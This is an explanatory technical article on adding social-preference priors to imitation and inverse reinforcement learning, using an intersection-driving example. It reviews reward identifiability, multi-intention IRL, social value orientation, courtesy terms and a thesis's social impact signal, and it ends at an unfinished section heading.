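# Adding social-preference priors to imitation learning without losing competence

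## Why does imitation leave social behaviour undecided?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a skill from recordings of people or programs that already have it. Engineers use it when the goal of a task is hard to write down, as in driving. The recordings also capture how the demonstrators treat others, such as how often a driver makes someone else brake or how a player divides a prize. A social-preference prior is a term that a designer adds to the learning objective to choose that behaviour deliberately, while the system still learns the skill from the recordings.

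A car could learn to drive through a crossing without lights, signs or agreed priority from a thousand recordings of human drivers. In every recording, another vehicle approaches from the side. In half of them the driver pushes through and the other vehicle brakes, and in the rest the driver stops at the line and lets the other vehicle pass. Everyone arrives without a crash. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reduces such a crossing to a five-by-five grid. The learning car travels east, another vehicle travels north, and their paths meet in the middle cell. The learning car can wait or move forward. The other vehicle always drives on, except that it waits for a step when moving would put both cars in that cell. Pushing through is therefore as safe as yielding here, and success at the task gives no reason to prefer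 either.

The people in the recordings are the *demonstrators*. Each recording is a sequence of states (positions and speeds) and actions. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. A *reward* r(s, a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

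*Behavioural cloning* copies the policy directly by fitting a function that predicts the recorded action from the recorded state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) first infers a reward under which the recorded behaviour makes sense, then computes a policy for that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that inferring the reward is worthwhile when the learner must outperform the human, carry over to new environments, or be interpretable to people.

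The detour needs a model of how demonstrators choose. Perfect optimality is too strict, since people make mistakes. A common substitute is the *maximum-entropy* demonstrator, who maximises return plus a bonus for the randomness of his or her choices. With a weight of one on the bonus, the choices follow

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

where Q, the *soft Q-function*, is the expected future reward of an action for such an agent:

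Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

The driver's choice depends only on differences in Q. If the Q-value of pushing exceeds that of yielding by 4, the driver pushes 98 per cent of the time, and if the two values are equal, the driver is equally likely to do either. IQ-Learn, the algorithm that Koev modifies, learns Q directly and computes the reward from it.

A *regulariser* is an extra term in a learning objective that favours some solutions over others, and a social-preference prior enters IRL as one. *Competence* means success at the task itself. For the car, this means reaching the far side within the time limit and without a collision. Speed is excluded because a driver who yields arrives later than one who pushes ahead, so counting arrival time would make every gain in courtesy a loss of skill by definition. In a game, competence means finishing it, and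 for a language model it also includes performance on tasks unrelated to the steering.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Suppose for a moment that all thousand drivers yield. The recordings now agree completely, and they still do not determine a reward.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which formally defined the field's problem, characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy earns the same under it. No observation of optimal behaviour can rule this reward out, though *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the subject, counts it among the silly answers. To address this, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

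The maximum-entropy model offers another way to stop a zero reward from explaining all behaviour. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) explain in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a strongly convex penalty on the policy, such as negative entropy, gives every reward exactly one optimal policy. A constant reward, including zero, can then explain only one policy. In an endless task with the same two actions in every state, that policy chooses between them at random.

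A subtler family of rewards survives. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. Along a trajectory, each step's +γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ, which is discounted by γ, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Jeon and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any convex policy penalty of this kind, including the entropy bonus.

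At the crossing, let Φ be 5 when the car stands at the line and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward then contains a bonus of 5γ for stopping at the line. This bonus changes no decision, because a small deduction for each step of waiting and a deduction of 5 on leaving the line cancel it. An engineer who inspected only the entry for stopping would take it for courtesy, but the same yielding driver can have a reward with a large entry there or none.

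Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much of this ambiguity remains. They use "partial identifiability" to mean that the behaviour narrows down the reward without determining it. They cover the three standard models of a demonstrator: perfectly optimal, maximum-entropy, and Boltzmann-rational, the last of which applies the same exponential rule to ordinary optimal values. They prove that under all three models the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it inferred it, but they cannot guarantee this for a new environment.

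Engineers often store a reward as a table over states and actions alone, with the expected effect of the next state already included. On a dry road, braking brings the car to the line, so the table adds the 5γ to the reward for braking. On ice, the car brakes and slides past the line. It still receives the 5γ but never enters the state where that term would be cancelled, so the reward now favours braking. Skalse and Abate make the general point that a reward depending on the next state is equivalent to its averaged version only for one particular set of transition probabilities.

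More recordings of the same crossing would not identify the demonstrator's reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch start from this fact and characterise which rewards remain possible when the objective includes an entropy term. Observing the demonstrator in several different environments narrows the set of possible rewards. However, Skalse and Abate find that a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

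### Drivers who disagree

Putting the pushing drivers back into the recordings creates a different problem, because no single driver matches the average behaviour in the recordings.

At the moment of decision, half of the recorded actions are "push" and half are "yield". A maximum-entropy learner that fits one reward to all of them matches those frequencies, and the formula for π then fixes the gap in value:

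Q(push) − Q(yield) = log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

Jeon and colleagues show that one valid answer to the inference problem is r(s, a) = log π(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrators' own probabilities. Here pushing and yielding both get log ½, about −0.69, so the learner infers a driver who doesn't care who goes first. But if the pushers really have a gap of +4 and the yielders one of −4, each driver follows their own preference 98% of the time, and none of them has the indifference the learner inferred.

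The learner averages the drivers' probabilities of pushing and then infers one set of values from the result. In the symmetrical case this matches the average of the drivers' preferences, so Koev's description of a collapse into an "arbitrary average" fits, but in general the two differ. With 80 per cent pushers and 20 per cent yielders, and the same gaps of 4, the average gap is 2.4. The pooled pushing rate is 79 per cent, however, which gives a fitted gap of log(0.79/0.21), or about 1.3. The fitted reward therefore understates how firmly the majority prefers to push.

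In practice, a small imbalance in the data may keep a learner from settling at indifference. If the thousand recordings hold 520 pushes and 480 yields, the fitted gap is 0.08. A car that samples its actions will push 52 per cent of the time, while a car that always takes the higher-valued action will push every time. Koev describes the reward learned from evenly divided data as falling arbitrarily onto one mode or oscillating between the two. The thesis also considers a majority of safe recordings contaminated by a minority of adversarial ones. The learner then picks up some of the adversarial intent, and its collision rate rises above that of a safe driver.

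Pooling can also damage competence. Suppose half the recorded drivers push through at 10 metres per second and half yield at 0, and a behavioural clone predicts the car's speed by least squares. Its best single prediction is 5 metres per second. No demonstrator entered the crossing at that speed, and a car that does may well reach the middle at the same time as the other vehicle.

The learner cannot detect that there are two kinds of driver if it sees each driver cross only once. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two accounts of random-looking choice are the same model. In one, the agent values randomness for its own sake. In the other, the agent always takes the best option, but the options receive small private shocks, such as moods, that the observer cannot see. No amount of recorded states and actions can distinguish the two. With only one crossing per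 driver, a third account also fits the recordings, because five hundred drivers who always push and five hundred who always yield leave the same recordings as a thousand who each toss a coin.

### What a prior changes at no cost, and what it has to override

The two ambiguities call for different things from a prior, and it is easy to run them together.

A prior that only chooses between rewards producing the same behaviour in the demonstrations doesn't worsen the fit to them. If all thousand drivers yield at the recorded crossing, the designer can favour the reward with the large entry for stopping or the reward without it, and the car will yield there just as often. The choice may matter in conditions the recordings never covered, such as on ice or at a roundabout.

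A prior that chooses between demonstrators makes the policy fit the recordings less well, and we can calculate by how much for the half-and-half crossing. A policy that pushes half the time assigns each recorded action a log-probability of log 0.5, or −0.69. If the designer wants a car that yields nine times out of ten, its average log-probability over the same recordings is ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.1, or −1.20. The fit is worse by 0.51 per crossing, or about 511 over a thousand crossings. Reshaping the reward cannot remove this loss, because it comes from the behaviour itself.

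An ordinary Bayesian prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence, and its weight stays fixed as evidence accumulates. With enough recordings, the evidence that half the drivers push would outweigh a prior that favours yielding. For the designer's preference to persist, its weight has to grow with the data. It then specifies what the car should do regardless of what the demonstrators did, which is why Koev calls the regulariser a normative prior.

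Koev's description of the regulariser nevertheless better suits the case where it sacrifices less fit to the data. According to the thesis, the regulariser selects, among the rewards that adequately explain the data, the one closest to the designer's target. On evenly mixed data, every reward that explains the choices exactly produces a driver that chooses between the two options with equal probability, so none produces a courteous driver. The description holds only if "adequately" allows a misfit of half a unit per crossing.

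Competence may survive such an override because the drivers differ only in a handful of states near the line, where both options lead safely across. All thousand keep to the road, brake in time and avoid the other vehicle. Koev therefore intends the imitation term to teach the physics of driving from the whole data set, and the regulariser to determine only how the car treats its neighbours. Whether the two stay separate when a network has to learn both at once is an empirical question.

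### Can simplicity choose instead?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits, cannot identify what demonstrators want if they may be irrational. If this argument is right, designers cannot rely on it as a neutral principle to avoid making that choice themselves.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward and a *planner*, a function that turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. The paper's first theorem says that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner simply returns the observed policy regardless of the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, then, behaviour places no restriction on the reward. Whatever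 policy a learner then adopts, its regret under some candidate reward is at least half of the worst possible.

Results of this type usually dissolve once one penalises complexity. This one does not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and exhibit three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be. Applied to a driver who yields, they run as follows:

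- The driver wants nothing, and yields by a fixed rule.
- The driver looks one step ahead, and wants exactly the action that he or she in fact takes in each state, for no further reason.
- The driver has the opposite of those wants, and always picks the most unwanted action.

Each of these explanations is the policy plus a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to produce the policy. The sensible explanation is that the driver cares somewhat about others, dislikes waiting and sometimes misjudges a gap. An explanation that reverses the sign of the reward, and has the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given, produces the same behaviour and is nearly the same length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a considerate driver from an inconsiderate one who always acts against his or her own preferences.

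The argument has weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. Program length depends on the programming language, and one can design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest code. The propositions therefore cover only "reasonable" languages, but there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable. The claim that the sensible explanation is markedly longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, and its support is qualitative: biases have intricate and oddly specific magnitudes, American and Indian subjects explain the same conduct differently, and centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple recipe.

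That conjecture can be challenged. If human behaviour comes from something like goals and planning, the shortest description of it may include them, and the sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones. But the explanations would only be tied, and the mirror-image explanation would still be among them. It is also doubtful that people have a single fixed reward. If they don't, the shortest predictor of their behaviour need not include rewards at all.

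Another reply, that the argument proves too much, seems fair for prediction but fails when someone acts on one part of an explanation alone. Physicists split a system's history into laws and initial conditions, and physics works even though the same trick produces absurd splits there. Similarly, all the explanations of the driver predict the same driving. But a machine that takes the reward from the mirror-image explanation and pursues it competently will do the reverse of what the driver wanted.

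Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and proposes to find a minimal set.

Not knowing a demonstrator's real preferences matters little if a car only has to reproduce a crossing. Skalse and Abate note that the inferred preferences need not match the real ones, provided they help the learner to imitate. The uncertainty becomes a serious problem when a designer wants the car to learn kindness from the recordings. A driver who yields out of consideration and one who yields out of timidity stop at the same line, and a preference for simpler explanations cannot settle which of them the car should copy in an unfamiliar situation. Armstrong and Mindermann have in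 mind normative assumptions that would help a learner find out what the demonstrators want. A social-preference prior is also a normative assumption, but it specifies what the learner should do when the demonstrators want different things.

### Recovering several rewards

The main alternative to a prior is to model the disagreement among demonstrators. *Multi-intention* IRL assumes that the recordings come from several types of demonstrator, and infers both the type of each recording and a separate reward for each type. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) traces the problem to work by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues in 2011.

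The early methods use expectation maximisation, which alternates between using provisional rewards to compute the probability that each recording came from each type, and refitting each type's reward to the recordings, weighted by those probabilities. At the crossing, this works well once each driver appears several times. If a driver pushes at nine of ten crossings, the value gaps are +4 and −4, and the two types are equally common, the odds that the driver is a pusher are e³² to one, or tens of trillions to one. With only one crossing per driver, the procedure cannot identify the types, because any two types whose pushing rates average one half fit the recordings equally well.

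The procedure can also settle on a poor solution if its initial guesses are poor. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) cluster the recordings first and start from those clusters. They prove that this starting point is already close to the best set of rewards if the behaviours are at least mildly distinct.

The number of types is a harder problem, because someone usually has to specify it. With only one type, the learner returns the indifferent driver again. If there are too many, it may split drivers who yield into early and late brakers, and learn two rewards for a single attitude. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number from the data, and its experiments confirm that setting it too low or too high does harm.

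Earlier methods infer the reward that would most probably have led to each recording and group the recordings by reward, so errors in the rewards spoil the groups and vice versa. CoMI-IRL, a system by Mone and colleagues, groups the recordings by behaviour before inferring any rewards. A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies current language models, converts each recording into a point in an abstract space. It is trained to place two slightly perturbed versions of the same recording close together and different recordings far apart. A graph algorithm then finds the clusters without a preset number, and ordinary IRL infers one reward per cluster. The paper compares CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, an earlier system that needs the number of behaviour types in advance. The tests set that number to 3, 6 or 12, whether or not it was correct, and CoMI-IRL found better clusters and rewards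 without being given any number.

None of this determines how the car should drive. Koev's main objection to multi-intention IRL is that it returns several rewards but no way to choose which one the deployed policy should follow. Koev also doubts that the clusters always correspond to recognisable ways of driving, since with neural-network rewards they may be artefacts of the clustering. Koev is close to this work, as Mone co-supervised the thesis and Cavalcante Siebert advised it. Even if the clusters are good, someone still has to pick the yielders' reward over the pushers', which is the same choice that setting a social prior would have required at the start.

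Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to giving a designer something to adjust. They model each agent as weighing its own welfare against that of others, and find that they can reliably separate an agent's own goals from its altruism by observing it in varied groups. They can then generate behaviour at any desired level of altruism, even where the demonstrators covered only a narrow range. This method requires a variety of groups, which a log of passing traffic may not contain.

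In Koev's scheme, the designer sets a target in advance, as a single social angle that weights concern for others against the car's own progress, and the learner recovers one reward biased towards that target. This reward may describe a driver who appears nowhere in the recordings, whereas a cluster of yielders consists of driving that real people did. But the car still learns to steer and brake from all thousand recordings, while a car trained only on the yielders learns from five hundred and never sees anyone go first.

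## How can a social orientation be written as a reward?

To set a target in advance, a designer needs to score how considerate each action is. Psychologists and economists developed formulas for this long before roboticists needed them, but the formulas do not all measure the same thing. At the crossing, a car could earn reward whenever the other driver does well, regardless of the cause. It could instead lose reward only for making that driver worse off, or for any gap between the two drivers' outcomes.

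### An angle between self and others

*Social value orientation* is a person's preference about how to divide a reward with someone else. Psychologists often express it as an angle, following the *ring measure* that Wim Liebrand and Charles McClintock published in 1988. Participants repeatedly choose between two ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. The total amounts each side receives are the coordinates of a point, with the participant's total on the horizontal axis and the stranger's on the vertical. The direction from the origin to that point is the participant's orientation, which is 0° for someone who considers only their own share and 90° for someone who considers only the stranger's.

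Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use the angle to weight the terms of a driver's reward:

R = cos α · (own reward) + sin α · (other driver's reward)

An egoistic driver (0°) ignores the other driver's reward, a prosocial driver (45°) weights both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver (90°) ignores their own. A competitive driver (−45°) maximises how far their own reward exceeds the other driver's. Psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite classify about half of people as prosocial and about 40 per cent as individualistic, so a model in which everyone drives selfishly would be wrong about at least half of them.

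Villin and Dimitrakakis use an equivalent form, which adds w times the average reward of the others to an agent's own reward. For two drivers, w is the tangent of α, so a weight of 1 corresponds to 45°, a weight of −1 corresponds to the competitive −45°, and no finite weight reaches 90°.

Koev keeps the cosine and sine but applies them to an own-task term and a social term, both written by the designer. Suppose the car at the crossing has three options, with these total scores:

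| Option | Own-task | Social | R at 0° | R at 45° | R at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 8 | −2 | 8 | 4.2 | −2 |
| Yield once, then cross | 6 | 1 | 6 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Never cross | −5 | 3 | −5 | −1.4 | 3 |

Going first has a higher reward than yielding when 8 cos α − 2 sin α > 6 cos α + sin α, which means tan α < 2/3, or α below about 34°. Above that angle, yielding has the highest reward until tan α reaches 11/2, at about 80°. Beyond that, the own-task term has so little weight that never crossing has the highest reward.

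Koev chose the cosine and sine partly because they rotate smoothly from a purely individual objective to a purely social one, but the car's behaviour changes abruptly. The car behaves identically with targets of 35° and 79°, but at 81° it never crosses.

The meaning of the angle also depends on the units of the two terms. In the ring measure both totals are money, so 45° means that a dollar for the stranger counts as much as a dollar for oneself. Designed scores have no common unit. If the designer multiplied every social score in the table by ten, going first would score highest only below 4°, and never crossing would score highest from 29° upwards. A "prosocial" target of 45° would then produce the car that blocks its lane for ever. The names of the orientations keep their meaning from psychology only if the designer puts both terms on comparable scales.

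McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treat the angle as a target for the outcome instead of a pair of weights. Their game-playing agents maximise

U = r − w · |α − θ|, where θ = arctan(average reward of the others / r).

Here r is the agent's own reward, θ is the angle of the rewards the agent and its partner received, and w is the penalty for each degree between θ and the target angle. This formula and the weighted sum can favor different choices when one option is large but unequal and the other is small but equal. Suppose an agent at 45° can have 10 for itself and 0 for a partner, or 4 each. Under the weighted sum it takes the 10, because the total is larger. Under McKee and colleagues' formula, the unequal split misses the target by 45° and the equal split matches it exactly, so the agent shares if w is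 above about 0.13 per degree. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so 1 each matches 45° as well as 100 each does. The agent prefers 100 each only because its own reward r is larger.

Koev checks a finished policy by comparing α, which the designer set as a pair of weights, with the angle recovered from the policy's average own-task and social returns. The designer expects the two to be close, but a car that maximises the 45° reward perfectly will yield at the crossing, and its scores of 6 and 1 give an angle of about 9°. The recovered angle shows which way a policy leans, but a gap between it and α does not by itself mean that training failed.

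### Unequal outcomes

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality as such. For two people, their model of *inequity aversion* is

U = x − e · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0)

where x is one's own payoff and y the other person's. The weight e, often called envy, is how much one minds being behind, and g, often called guilt, is how much one minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that e is at least as large as g, and that g is below 1, so that nobody would burn money merely to shrink their own lead. In larger groups, the gaps to all the others are averaged.

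If we treat the social score as the other driver's payoff, going first leaves the car 10 ahead and is worth 8 − 10g. Yielding leaves it 5 ahead and is worth 6 − 5g, which is better once g passes 0.4. Never crossing leaves the car 8 behind and is worth −5 − 8e, which is less than yielding for every weight the model allows. No setting therefore produces a car that never crosses, which suits a designer who wants courtesy without self-sacrifice.

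However, inequity aversion depends on comparing the two payoffs directly. Adding 10 to every social score leaves the choice under the weighted sum unchanged, but going first now gives 8 to each driver. Because the payoffs are equal, the car goes first whatever its inequity-aversion weights are. Inequity aversion suits games in which everyone collects the same apples or coins. McKee and colleagues study such games and liken their populations of 45° agents to the inequity-averse agents of earlier work. In traffic, the designer would first have to find a common measure, such as seconds lost.

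### Harm compared with a reference case

Other drivers may do well or badly for reasons that have nothing to do with the car. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, therefore count only the extra cost that the car causes. Their car minimises its own cost plus w times a courtesy term:

courtesy term = max(0, C − C_ref)

C is the other driver's cost given what the car plans to do, and C_ref is the lowest cost that driver could have had in a reference case. Because of the maximum, the car gets no credit for making the driver better off than in the reference case. Sun and colleagues justify this with *prospect theory*, according to which people feel a loss from their reference point more strongly than an equal gain.

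The result then depends on the reference case, and Sun and colleagues try three: the simulated car is not on the road, it is there only to help the human driver, or it carries on as it was. For a lane change or a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, all three give the same result, because in each the human would have driven on undisturbed. As w rises, the simulated car leaves a larger gap when it merges in front of the human. If the human is going fast enough, it merges behind.

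The choice among the three reference cases changes what the courteous car does when a human wants to turn right into the path of a car coming straight from the left. If the reference is an empty road or a helpful car, the courteous car slows down and lets the human go first. If the reference is a car that keeps going, the human would have had to wait anyway, so driving on leaves the human no worse off, and the courteous car goes first. Choosing a reference case therefore sets a right-of-way rule, even if the designer leaves the choice implicit. The weight w also matters. When it was high enough, a simulated car that was courteous to one human backed up to block a third vehicle from getting in that human's way.

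Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, still use the road without the car as the reference case, but compare behaviour instead of cost. They predict the probability of each course the other driver could take, once with the car present and once without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and the courtesy reward is e^(−D). The reward is 1 if the car doesn't change the probabilities and approaches 0 as the difference grows. Any change lowers the reward, even one the other driver would welcome.

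Courtesy of this kind can mean speeding up as well as slowing down. In simulated roundabout entries, courteous cars sped up to leave room behind them when they arrived first and braked when they arrived later. On average, they kept 10.3 metres from the other vehicle, compared with 8.7 for egoistic cars, and got through the encounter slightly sooner (4.4 seconds compared with 4.6).

### Koev's social impact signal

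To compute courtesy, a car needs a model of what the other driver wants and how he or she will respond. Koev's social term requires only positions and speeds. It applies inside an *influence zone*, the part of the road where the car can affect its neighbours. In the simulated intersection, this is the last stretch of the car's approach lane and the lanes through the junction, and only cross-traffic within 20 metres counts. Outside the zone the term is zero. Inside it,

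r_social = 0.2 · (1 − v/v_max) · n − 1.0 · Σ d_i

where v is the car's speed, n is the number of neighbours nearby, and d_i is the speed that neighbour i has just lost, divided by 5 metres per second and capped at 1. Losses below 1 metre per second are supposed to count as nothing, so that ordinary fluctuations in traffic do not become the car's fault. (Koev's printed formula takes the larger of the loss and this threshold, which would charge the car for every neighbour whether or not it braked. The accompanying explanation describes the intended behaviour.) A collision with a neighbour brings a further large penalty.

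A car standing still near two approaching vehicles earns 0.4 at each step. A car that drives through at full speed and slows one neighbour by 3 metres per second earns nothing for yielding and loses 0.6. Koev designed the signal so that a car cannot earn social reward merely by being far from others who are doing well.

The formula is simple because it leaves out the comparison central to courtesy. Koev describes the signal as inspired by counterfactuals, but it does not calculate what would have happened otherwise, so the car loses reward even when a neighbour inside the range brakes for some other vehicle. The yielding part rewards only slowness, so a car that clears the junction quickly to make room, as Wang and colleagues' courteous car does, earns nothing for it. The car also earns the yielding reward again at every step. As long as new traffic keeps arriving, it therefore gains more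 from waiting long after the other vehicles could have passed safely than from yielding once.

Koev acknowledges that the designer still has to write the social term by hand and redraw the influence zone for each kind of road. The term also covers only vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists would need their own terms, and someone would have to decide how much each group counts. The definition varies even within the thesis. In the five-by-five grid, the social term is the other vehicle's reward, which is 10 for arriving and −1 for each step.

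### Telling the behaviours apart

A social term can steer a learner only if it takes different values for the behaviours the designer wants to distinguish, a property called *separability*. If yielding once and never crossing had the same social score, only the own-task term could distinguish them, and even a 90° target would not favour either.

Koev abandons the usual definition of social value orientation, in which the social term is the average reward of the other drivers, citing separability. The evidence comes from three *experts*, driving programs trained directly on the combined reward at 0°, 45° and 90° in the simulated intersection. The table gives their average returns per episode, own-task first and social second, under each definition.

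| Expert | With others' average reward | With the impact signal |
|---|---|---|
| Egoistic (0°) | 8.17 and 7.00 | 7.13 and −2.00 |
| Prosocial (45°) | 6.76 and 12.16 | 4.88 and 0.68 |
| Altruistic (90°) | 2.47 and 12.24 | 0.01 and 1.76 |

When the signal is others' average reward, the prosocial and altruistic experts score almost the same, 12.16 and 12.24. Koev reports a *Cohen's d* (the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation) of −0.02, where the minus sign means that the more altruistic expert scores higher. With the impact signal, the gap grows to a d of −0.17, which is still negligible on the scale that Koev uses because its size is below 0.2. If the returns follow a bell curve, a random episode from the altruistic expert would have a higher impact score than one from the prosocial expert only about 55 per cent of the time.

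The change also made the egoistic and prosocial experts harder to tell apart. Others' average reward separated them well, with a d of −1.17, but the impact signal separates them much less, with a d of −0.46. For a road vehicle, choosing the prosocial expert over the egoistic one is the more useful distinction, because the altruistic expert barely makes progress.

Koev argues that a small gap is enough because more social experts score higher in every comparison, so small pushes during training add up in one direction. But the direction is just as consistent under the definition Koev rejected, where the averages also rise, from 7.00 to 12.16 to 12.24. Any advantage of the impact signal must therefore come from its larger gap between the prosocial and altruistic experts, not from a more reliable direction.

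When the averages are put into the formula for R with others' average reward, the prosocial expert scores highest at every target from about 15° to 89°, and the altruistic expert leads only in the last degree. With the impact signal, the prosocial expert leads from about 40° to 77°, and the altruistic expert leads in the remaining 13 degrees. The larger gap makes altruism easier to select, but the prosocial target of 45° is now only five degrees from the range where the egoistic expert scores highest. At 45°, the prosocial expert's lead over the egoistic one falls from 2.65 to 0.30, while returns vary by several points between episodes.

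These figures deserve some caution because the own-task returns also differ between the two columns, so the comparison changed more than the social term. The table also supports the doubt about checking a policy by its recovered angle. The prosocial expert learned directly from the 45° reward, without imitation, yet its returns of 4.88 and 0.68 correspond to an angle of about 8°.

The near-tie may not have been a defect. If other drivers do equally well whether the car yields once or never crosses, then never crossing brings no extra benefit to anyone, and a measure of their welfare should give the two the same score. The impact signal separates them at least partly because it rewards each step spent standing still. A designer who only wants a considerate car has little reason to prefer a social term that favours never crossing. Koev, however, needs the separation to show that the same recordings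 can yield three distinct kinds of driver.

### Where do the weights come from?

Once the terms are fixed, the social term needs a weight. The most studied approach is to infer it from people's behaviour. Schwarting and colleagues estimate a driver's angle during the drive. For each candidate angle, their system predicts how a driver with that angle would move, assuming all the drivers respond to one another as well as they can. It then favours the angles whose predictions lie closest to the actual path.

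They tested this on 92 motorway merges from NGSIM, a set of traffic recordings from American highways. A model of interacting but egoistic drivers had 0.947 times the prediction error of a model that treats each car in isolation. Giving drivers the best fixed social angle reduced this ratio to 0.821, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it to 0.753. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from the social angle, and the rest came from modelling the interaction.

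Sun and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to test whether human drivers are courteous. They took 153 left lane changes from the same collection, fitted two versions of a driver's cost function to 100 of them, and tested both on the other 53. The first version contained only self-interested features (speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and safety), and the second added the courtesy term. The second fitted the training data better, but Sun and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, since an extra feature almost always improves that fit. On the 53 unseen lane changes, the paths planned with the courtesy term were also closer to the human drivers' paths than those planned without it, and left more room for the driver behind.

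This is good evidence that the courtesy term helps to predict lane changes. It is weaker evidence about motives, since fear of a rear-end collision would produce the same large gap unless the safety feature fully captures that fear. The fitted weights also trade off strongly against one another. Adding courtesy lowered the weight on keeping to the speed limit by a factor of about 100 and raised one of the comfort weights by a similar factor. The courtesy weight from this model therefore can't be expected to produce the same driving in a model with different features.

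Inferred weights also vary with the situation. Wang and colleagues estimated how much 219 pairs of drivers at three roundabouts cared about their own progress, about courtesy, and about making the other driver's behaviour predictable. At an American roundabout with stop signs, courtesy was the strongest motive 49 per cent of the time for entering drivers and 43 per cent of the time for drivers already inside, who had the right of way. For entering drivers, the figure was 31 per cent at another American roundabout with only yield signs and 14 per cent at a German one with yield signs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two roundabouts with yield signs to culture, but it rests on one roundabout per country and about 25 pairs of drivers at each. Their method may also overstate courtesy, because it counts drivers who hurry out of a roundabout as making room for others when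 they may simply be in a hurry.

Using the estimated weights, rather than assuming that drivers were egoistic, reduced the error in predictions one second ahead by 19 per cent for drivers entering the roundabout, but by only 3 per cent for drivers inside it.

Villin and Dimitrakakis separate an agent's altruism from its own goals by observing the agent in varied groups, and they prove when this works. If each agent appears in two groups whose other members make the environment respond differently enough, the recordings determine its altruism weight exactly and its own goals up to a constant. This is because an explanation that swaps some altruism for a change in the agent's goals might fit one group but will fail in the other. The proof assumes that agents know each other's goals and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

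In their experiments on randomly generated three-player games, their best method recovered altruism with an error of 0.024 when given data from several groups and 0.352 from only one, where an error of 1 is no better than guessing. They then built a small kitchen game with three simulated chefs, two on each shift, who were all indifferent or slightly hostile to one another. They replaced one chef with a new partner, built from the goals the method inferred from recordings of the shifts, and varied the partner's altruism. When the recordings covered all three pairings, the benefit to the remaining chef closely matched that from an ideal partner who knew the true goals. The error was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the recordings covered one pairing. Under a competing method, increasing the intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner was trying to help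 with the wrong goals.

All of these demonstrators were programs with a fixed altruism weight. Human drivers seem less constant in the roundabout data, and Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers behaved more competitively than the drivers around them. An altruism weight inferred from merges might therefore reflect the situation more than the driver's general disposition.

These methods mostly take the meaning of the social term as given and infer its weight. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn both. They start with a list of named values and represent each as a separate component of the reward. Their algorithms learn a function that scores how well an action serves each value, and then the weights that a particular agent places on the values. They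 use both demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours, in a simulated firefighting task and a route-choice task modelled on Shanghai's roads. The weights are harder to learn in the route-choice task because the values are correlated. This is another instance of the separability problem, since it is hard to tell from a driver's choices which of two values the driver cares about if the routes that serve one nearly always serve the other.

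Even when this kind of inference works, it gives the weight that people use, and Sun and colleagues warn that this may not be the weight a designer wants. They suggest that a car could be more courteous than human drivers, particularly when it carries no passengers, but admit that the weight is difficult to set. McKee and colleagues trained populations of altruistic agents with different values of w and kept the value that gave the highest total reward for the group, which was 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in the other. To use this method, a designer must first decide that the group's total reward is what matters, and must have a simulator in which to test the values.

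## How is the social prior added to the learning objective?

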